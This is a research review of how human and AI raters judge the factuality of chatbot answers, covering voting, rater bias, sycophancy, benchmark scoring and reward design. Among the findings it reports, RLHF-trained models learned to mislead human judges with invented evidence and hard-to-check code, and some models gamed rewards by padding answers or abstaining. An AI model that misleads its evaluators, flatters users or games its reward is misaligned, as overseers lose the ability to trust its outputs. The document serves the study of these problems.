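Real majority votes are right less often than the calculation predicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study mostly about combining human and AI ratings, 475 online workers judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. With about 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time, so voting produced little more than a third of the predicted gain. An appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same vote,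 without explaining the difference, but that is also well short of the predicted 90%.

One likely reason is that some items are hard for everyone. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the sentences but only 35% of the time on the rest. Their average is still 75%, but a vote among five now has very different effects on the two groups:

| | Share of sentences | One rater right | Majority of five right |
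|---|---|---|---|
| Easier sentences | 80% | 85% | 97% |
| Harder sentences | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| All sentences | 100% | 75% | 83% |

Majority voting corrects scattered mistakes on the easier sentences but makes the results worse on the harder ones, where most raters are wrong. Increasing the number of raters to 100 would make the majority right about nearly every easier sentence and wrong about nearly every harder one, so overall accuracy would fall to about 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, its majority vote converges on the truth only if shared influences never push the chance of a correct vote below one half.

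Raters also share errors because they rely on the same evidence. If the top search results date the Marley museum to 1987, most raters who stop there will vote for 1987. *Odds Law* gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of a vote. If *n* raters' errors have a correlation of γ, their votes carry about as much information as those of

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

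independent raters. In the example with easier and harder sentences, the correlation is 0.21, so five raters are worth about 2.7 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, even 1,000 raters are worth only about ten.

The clearest measurements of shared errors come from panels of AI raters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a unanimous verdict from ten AI judges is worth only about 3.5 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. People may share fewer errors than language models do, so these figures can't be applied to them directly. To measure how often its human raters share errors, a company could use a method from *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis. It would group the raters into threes and compare the accuracy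 of each group's majority on hidden test items with what independent errors would give.

Two details of the Google DeepMind study may also have lowered the majority vote's score. The researchers counted every tie as "inaccurate", which must have produced errors on some true sentences. The reference labels were also majority votes, from three trained raters. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but if 5% were wrong, a perfect rater would have scored 95%.

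A majority vote isn't always the best way to combine ratings. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators check each of 1,913 claims from chatbot answers in Japanese. If only one annotator found evidence for or against a claim, the researchers used that annotator's rating. They took a majority vote only when annotators had found evidence on both sides. This suits fact-checking, because failing to find a page is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. But it also lets one annotator who misreads a page overrule two careful colleagues.

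### Time, expertise and access to sources

More time helps only if raters use it well. Jain and colleagues' workers rated about 25 sentences an hour, while Huang and colleagues found that one difficult claim could take hours to check. In their pilot study, people checked the first few claims in a report carefully and then lost concentration, so longer sessions can produce worse labels. When Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, raters slowed down, but their accuracy on hard sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance.

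When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of workers on all the sentences, individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, a larger gain than the majority vote had brought. Practice seems to explain the improvement, though some of it may be because the better raters were more likely to come back.

Expertise helps most when it matches the claim closely. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes on a report about models that retrieve documents, though both topics belong to the same field. A second rater from a neighbouring specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Seniority did not make up for a lack of current knowledge, since established researchers often paid less attention to fine details than PhD students did.

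Raters can't settle every claim, even with good sources. Niwa and colleagues gave their annotators an average of 9.4 web pages per claim, all from government, news and other vetted sites, and only two claims had no pages. The annotators still couldn't settle 29% of the claims, and the work cost about $7.50 per claim. Finding the right passage seems to be harder than reading it. When two other people labeled 50 claims using the passages that the first annotators had used, all the labels matched on 94% of them. That figure measures agreement, and because everyone had the same passages, it would not reveal whether a passage itself was wrong.

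The evidence can also change after a rater has judged a claim correctly. SciFact has a claim, labeled true, that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The label matched a 2011 study, but newer research with longer follow-up has found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Niwa and colleagues attach a date to each label for this reason. Hidden test items need dates too, or a company may mark a rater wrong for an answer based on newer research.

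## What besides truth earns a good rating, and what do models learn from it?

Raters' mistakes do the most damage when they favour one kind of answer. Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers, one false but confident and the other true but hedged, and pick the false one 55% of the time. The reward model will learn to score the false answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points.

Training can turn this small gap into a large effect. If the language model is equally likely to write either answer at first, reinforcement learning with β at 0.5 would make it write the false one 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, a weaker penalty for change, it would do so 88% of the time. Best-of-*n* is worse still, because the false answer always ranks first. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one such bias, towards agreeing with users' false beliefs, and likewise treats the pressure of training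 as something engineers can adjust.

More ratings of the same kind do not help. With 100 comparisons, the true answer would get more votes than the false one about 13% of the time by luck, but with 1,000 comparisons that would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides factual errors. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error:

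| Hidden instruction about tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. Training on the crowd workers' labels would therefore have rewarded the less accurate style.

The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the two styles may not differ in accuracy. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too wide to be due to chance. The researchers also varied whether the language was simple or complex, but this made no significant difference to how many factual errors crowd workers reported.

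Overall scores were linked to tone too. Other crowd workers rated the answers from 1 to 5 for quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive people found the answers. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, the only model they describe as trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

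Raters may form a first impression of an answer and then judge everything else by it. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

### Agreement with the user

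Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its causes in 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared, taken from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic data set. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

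The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also preferred the truthful explanation overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

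These tests show what can happen in a bad case, because the team picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, using a similar reward model to find the most appealing one. When Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy during Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, some forms increased. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so human comparisons can't be the only cause.

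Researchers at Meta have since argued that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this account suggests, and often justified. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that an answer should agree with a user who is right. They had an AI rater judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it, in three sets of human comparisons. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

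| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Factual and valid | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Factual and contested | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Moral or interpersonal, and invalid | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Many pairs were ties, but among HH-RLHF pairs in which one answer was more agreeable, people chose that answer 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the opening example. Some of that preference is reasonable, because an agreeable answer can be confirming something true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may still learn the simpler rule that agreement earns a better rating.

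The differences between columns probably depend on who was choosing. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public who compare answers to their own questions, so someone who describes a quarrel and is told they were right has a personal stake in the answer they are rating. HH-RLHF's crowd workers pretended to be the user. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. A paid rater with no stake in the user's belief should be less easily swayed by flattery than the user, and companies that train on users' own votes lose that advantage.

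Factors other than human ratings also make chatbots agree with users. In the Meta study, placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, averaged over 14 models. An outside investigator who finds a sycophantic chatbot therefore can't assume that raters caused the sycophancy. That applies to the GPT-4o update of April 2025. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the update that month because the model had become excessively flattering.

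### More citations

The 2023 audit of AI search engines suggested that people like answers with poor citations, but the correlation was based on only four products. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, with 12,652 votes on 13 models. Between March and May 2025, visitors to a public website typed in their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models with web search, and voted for the better one. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much each feature of an answer added to its score.

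Voters favoured answers that cited more sources. The coefficient was 0.209 per unit on the study's normalised scale, so an answer one unit ahead would win about 55% of the votes if nothing else differed. Length had a larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.334, but it mattered much less for simple factual questions.

To test whether voters cared what the citations contained, the researchers had an AI system compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations added 0.29 to an answer's score, and irrelevant ones added almost as much, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant citations were close to the subject, which would make them convincing to anyone who didn't open the link.

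Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A model that cites many pages may also write fuller answers, and voters may have liked those. Unlike the raters discussed here, the voters were unpaid and had no guidelines, and a rater who must open every link would probably do better. But a company that trained its model on such votes would reward it nearly as much for an irrelevant link as for a good one.

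### Do models learn to fool raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model trained on human preferences with the biases above becomes better at convincing people that its wrong answers are correct.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Both tasks have reference labels. People without a time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, and a program had to pass the tests for its problem, which averaged 34 per problem. The models were small, with seven billion parameters each.

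The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the coding task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

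People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The results cover 250 questions per task:

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
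|---|---|---|---|
| Real correctness | Barely changed | Barely changed | Barely changed |
| Outputs people approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| People's judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty don't explain the result. With the task-specific reward, people's judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. People used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazy.

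After training, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the person judging the answer cited them as the reason for agreeing. Programs written after training were also harder to read, so people relied on their own simple tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

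When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, correctness rose and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the ordinary training. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two tasks, one level of skill per task and only yes-or-no judgements. The time limits also matter, because a rater with half an hour could have read the whole passage. Larger models might also have improved at the task itself, leaving less room for persuasion to raise their ratings.

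Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a discussion of the critique on the forum LessWrong, titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, one reader had asked Claude Fable 5 to search the code. It reported that the software cut off some of the models' inputs, but the reader hadn't checked this. If it is right, the reading model sometimes had to argue about parts of a passage it had never seen, which would encourage it to invent evidence.

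The critique weakens this experiment's evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it leaves the findings about human readers largely intact. Experienced readers with three minutes and the passage in front of them accepted most of the wrong answers, regardless of why the trained models wrote as they did.

In a version of the post on GreaterWrong, Chandna and colleagues also call it clearly true that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate evidence. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) all became more common on a test about shopping advice.

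### Scoring that rewards guessing

Benchmarks, like human raters, can reward a confident falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks do so by design, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so the model should always guess.

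Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first abstains (says "I don't know") and the second guesses, with a 30% chance of being right each time. The second gets 12 more right and 28 wrong, and the usual scoring ranks the second model first.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, an answer with probability *c* of being right earns *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*.

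| Threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (usual scoring) | 0 | 60 | 72 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 44 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −12 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −180 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model mark answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. The paper argues that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests all favor guessing over saying "I don't know".

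The calculation is sound, but critics can question how much it explains, because a benchmark changes a model only if somebody trains on it or uses its scores to choose between versions. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, concedes in *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees that benchmarks favour guessing, since a random choice among four options earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. But it adds that new scoring rules would affect training only where developers also use the benchmark as training data, and that teaching a model to be honest takes separate work.

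*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two explanations for false answers besides the scoring account: raters' preference for agreement, and a mathematical proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. A model can still avoid false answers by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be useless.

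Their scheme has limits, some of which they acknowledge. It treats every error as equally bad and suits single questions better than biographies or essays, where one answer can mix true, false and hedged statements. A model may also abstain more without following the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the Nature version of the paper, adds experiments in which four leading models were asked the SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining, according to the notes published with its code. These experiments can show whether a model responds to a stated rule, but not whether companies would train more honest models if the major benchmarks changed their scoring.

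### The same problem on a rating scale

Human rating scales can reward guessing too, and raters' oversights make it worse. Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 7. They give 7 to any answer they believe, 1 to any answer they catch as false, and 3 to "I don't know". If a model has a probability *c* of being right and raters catch a share *d* of false answers, the expected score for answering is

7 − 6*d*(1 − *c*).

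With perfect raters, answering earns a higher average rating than "I don't know" whenever the model has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If raters catch only 60% of false answers, even a model that is certain to be wrong averages 3.4 by answering, so "I don't know" is never the better choice for its rating. That detection rate isn't pessimistic, since the specialists in the previous section caught between 53% and 72% of planted errors when working alone.

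Kalai and colleagues' penalty is also calculated for a grader who makes no mistakes. If raters catch 60% of false answers and give the rest full marks, the penalty needed to make a model answer only when it is at least 75% sure rises from 3 points to about 5.7. That larger penalty would also apply whenever a rater mistakenly marked a true answer false.

Raters seem to dislike non-answers. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, refusals lowered overall quality scores more than any other type of error, and much more than factual errors did. Those refusals included replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that", so an honest "I don't know" with a useful pointer might score higher.

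### Changing the rating task

Scoring truth separately from style helps somewhat, but it isn't enough by itself. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers marked factual errors as a separate question, and the assertive tone still misled them. Raters who first checked an answer for specific errors did give overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other raters' scores. Wu and colleagues' sentence-level labels also helped, though their raters had the source passages to check against.

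A company could go further and hide an answer's style from whoever judges the facts. A rater who sees only "The museum opened in 1987", rewritten in neutral words, can't be swayed by the answer's tone. FActScore comes close to this by splitting answers into short claims, but Min and colleagues didn't test whether splitting removes the effect of confident wording.

Companies can also hide citations when raters are judging something other than sourcing. In a side experiment, Miroyan and colleagues compared a Gemini model with and without web search, and removed the links from the answers so that voters couldn't favour an answer for having them. The 544 votes showed no clear overall preference, but voters preferred the search version for factual questions, which suggests that good use of sources can earn votes without visible links.

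Raters can be required to copy out the supporting passage as evidence for their verdicts, as they were in the 2023 audit. Raters can't copy a passage that isn't in the source, so this should catch fabricated quotations like those in Wen and colleagues' reading task. They would need more than three minutes to do this, and none of these studies compared raters' accuracy with and without the requirement.

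Researchers have mainly used automatic scoring to test penalties for confident errors and credit for abstaining. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) rewards a model when the confidence it expresses, such as "sure" or "unsure", matches an estimate of its internal confidence. The researchers report that this made answers more reliable. But a model can be consistently confident in a false answer, and comparing the two kinds of confidence wouldn't reveal the error.

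Models can also exploit such rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models to state their confidence, and counted every abstention as a wrong answer. Under some reward formulas, a model could get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer with very low confidence than by trying to answer correctly, so the models learned to abstain. Formulas that removed this advantage generally reduced the abstentions. A rater who gives credit for "I don't know" should therefore also record whether the model could have answered the question.

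Developers can also encourage a model to abstain without retraining it, as DeepMind did with GopherCite's score threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) states the payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt, which works on models whose inner workings users can't access.

Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model picked less sycophantic answers when they inserted a request from the user for truthful replies before it scored them. Meta's researchers suggest recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data, so that agreeing with the user isn't the preferred answer when the user should be corrected. They haven't tested either idea by training a model on the resulting data.

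A company can test its own raters for biases by writing pairs of answers in which the false one is more assertive, more flattering or has more links, and mixing them into ordinary work as hidden test items. Telling a 55% preference apart from an even split takes almost 800 comparisons, far fewer than the tens of thousands used to train the early reward models.

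## Can AI systems replace or assist human raters?

Reinforcement learning takes more ratings than most companies would want to buy from people. One training run at Meta needed scores for about 16,000 long answers. Human fact-checkers would have cost over $60,000 at the rate Min and colleagues paid, about $4 per biography, and training would have stalled while they worked. Developers therefore use AI raters. Some of Google's contractors feared that their own ratings were training an AI rater to replace them.

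### How an AI rater checks an answer

Most AI raters for factuality follow much the same steps as FActScore's human fact-checkers. SAFE, from 2024, was an early example. It rewrote each claim so that it made sense on its own, dropped irrelevant claims and looked up the rest on Google. The AI rater that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind checks one sentence at a time:

1. **Split.** It breaks the sentence into claims.
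2. **Search.** It searches the web for reputable evidence about each claim.
3. **Choose evidence.** It copies out useful passages word for word, with links.
4. **Label.** It explains what the evidence shows, labels each claim and then labels the sentence.
5. **Combine.** The software repeats all of this 50 times, discards badly formatted results and takes the most common label. The share of the remaining runs that gave this label is the AI rater's confidence.

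Small choices in these steps can change the results considerably. VERISCORE checks each verifiable claim against ten web results. When Amatya and colleagues ran it twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered scores by about 20 points for models that wrote full answers.

On the 300 claims that two of the researchers labelled, VERISCORE matched their consensus 84% of the time, more often than they matched each other. This doesn't show that it was more accurate than either researcher, because a consensus removes some of each person's mistakes. Where both researchers agreed, VERISCORE was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support, so its scores probably understate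 models' accuracy.

### FACTS Grounding and its successor

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark that uses only AI raters for scoring. It has 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer must use only the document, and it fails if it contains even one unsupported claim.

Three models rate every answer, and the benchmark averages their scores. Google DeepMind (2024) picked models from three companies in case an AI rater favoured answers from its own model family. The models did score their own answers about 3% higher on average than other models' answers.

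The researchers tried seven sets of instructions for each AI rater on 402 answers that people had labelled. Because 87% of these answers were grounded, an AI rater that passed everything would have been right 87% of the time. The team therefore chose the instructions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded answers. These are the results for the instructions it chose:

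| AI rater | Matched the human label | Failed a grounded answer | Passed an ungrounded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 11.3% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0% | 5.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 17.2% | 32.3% |

Even the strictest of the three passed about a third of the ungrounded answers. The test contained only a few dozen of these, so the rates in the last column are rough, but errors this large would distort the benchmark's scores. If 80% of a model's answers were grounded, these error rates would lead Gemini to give it a score of 87%, Claude 80% and GPT-4o 73%. If the grounded share rose to 90%, the model's average score would rise by only about 4.4 points. The benchmark may still rank models in roughly the right order, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how many answers are grounded.

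A model could also score well by saying very little. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is grounded but useless. The three AI raters therefore check whether an answer addresses the request, and the benchmark disqualifies it if all three rate it as inadequate. This lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The filter is lenient. In a separate test, each AI rater seems to have missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate answers.

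*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same requests, replaced the AI raters with newer ones, and added tests of answering questions about images, recalling facts from memory and searching the web. For the image questions, people listed the essential facts, and an answer had to include them without contradicting anything. The AI rater caught 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, but 37% of the contradictions it flagged were false alarms.

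For the memory questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only rater. Relying on one model is less risky here because it only has to compare a short answer, such as "Corpus Christi, Texas", with a reference answer that three people have checked. The researchers also tried a panel of models from three companies, which produced the same relative rankings. In the results Google DeepMind (2025) announced, its own Gemini 3 Pro came first of 15 models overall, though OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher on groundedness.

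### What OpenAI's system cards report

AI companies also use AI raters to measure factuality for their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people agreed with its AI rater 75% of the time about whether claims were factual.

In an OpenAI chart of results from real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on, an AI rater marked 4.5% of claims by the thinking version of GPT-5 as incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3 model. Making fewer claims explains little of the difference, since correct claims per answer fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. But if people and the AI rater disagree about a quarter of claims, neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the true error rate. The comparison between the models is more reliable, provided the AI rater makes similar mistakes on both.

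Comparing models across reports is harder. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI warned that its graders and data sets change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. The warning accompanied tests of disallowed content, but the same reasoning applies to factuality. Changing guidelines cause the same problem with human raters, but a company can save an old AI rater and run it on new answers.

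### Training models on an AI rater's scores

An AI rater can replace the reward model in reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They first cut the time VERISCORE took to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds. An answer then earned

*F* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

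where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number that VERISCORE found support for. *W* is 1 if another AI rater preferred the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision (the share of claims with support), detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two.

Precision isn't enough by itself, because a model can increase its reward by padding an answer with easy facts nobody asked for. Suppose a model can make ten claims about a person that are certain to be right and ten more that each have a 50% chance of being right. If it includes all 20, the precision term averages 15/21, or 0.71. If it leaves out the doubtful ones, the term rises to 10/11, or 0.91. If it replaces them with ten easy facts about something else, the term rises to 20/21, or 0.95.

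Something like this happened in an early Meta experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers then trained versions with different parts of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o choosing the better answer in the last column:

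| What the reward counted | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision wrote the least useful answers. Adding relevance to precision fixed most of the problem with little downside, and the researchers chose that version as their main model. They did not have people check any of the results because of the expense.

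Other rewards lead a model to say less. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, another small model, one point only if its answer had no unsupported sentences. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the answers' coverage of what the questions called for, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1 using a checklist for each question, fell from 0.459 to 0.334.

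Their remedy was to pay for content as well:

0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*W*

Here *G* is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 if not, *C* is the checklist score, and *W* again rewards an answer that beats the original model's. This raised coverage to 0.499, but only 27.3% of answers were fully supported. Rewarding the checklist alone raised coverage further, to 0.546, but fewer than one in ten answers were fully supported. Whoever sets the weights is deciding how much error to accept in return for a fuller answer.

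Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used an even simpler reward and got better results. An AI rater compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, without splitting it into claims. The reward is

*r* = 1 if it finds no contradiction, and 0 otherwise.

After this training, the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly because the model made fewer false claims. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

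The reward doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, and it favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of not being contradicted, an answer with ten claims earns the point 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model counteracts this, but when the penalty was too weak, the model learned to write very short answers. The reward also doesn't penalize invented details that no web page mentions, because nothing contradicts them.

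For short questions, results depend heavily on the reward for "I don't know." The binary reward gives it the same score as a correct answer. With this reward, wrong answers on one set of questions fell from 71% to 27%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Under that rule, guessing gives a higher average reward than "I don't know" whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right.

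### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including Meta's. They could not fully reproduce any of them, and when they applied all five to the same base model, none clearly beat the model without this training. This is limited evidence against Meta's result, because their attempt at Meta's original setup used only a tenth as much training. But the large gains in Meta's paper still lack independent confirmation.

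The reproduction also shows that a precision score can be misleading. With one method, FAITH, the model's biographies had the highest precision but averaged only 0.6 claims each.

Padding was common too, including in the untrained model's biographies. Meta's reward gives credit for padding, but training doesn't seem to have made it worse in this experiment. When the researchers excluded irrelevant claims, precision fell by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 points for the model trained with Meta's method.

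### Sending the hard cases to people

AI raters can label some items and leave the rest to people. Jain and colleagues tested ways of combining the two on the 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers described in a previous section. They kept the AI rater's label when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time.

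| Who rated the sentences | Correct labels, all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people taking the 280 uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI rater's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI rater overall, but they improved the result because they rated only the sentences on which it was weak. These were about 15% of the sentences, so the method also saves work. It requires an AI rater whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which is not true of every model. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so it might work slightly less well on new ones.

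The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding people to take part in studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Trained fact-checkers might beat the AI rater on more than 280 sentences, so the study doesn't show how much work a company could safely take away from its best raters.

### When help makes people worse

The researchers also tested what to show people who rate the uncertain cases. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 70 people for each. Only showing the AI rater's search results and chosen quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. Individual raters who saw these were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those without help. Because the researchers tested nine kinds of help, a difference that size could be due to chance.

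The results are more convincing when split by whether the AI rater's verdict was right. Seeing the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right, and made little difference when it was wrong (64.0% with the evidence, 61.5% without). People who also saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the AI rater was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They relied on it too much, even though the instructions warned them that it could be mistaken.

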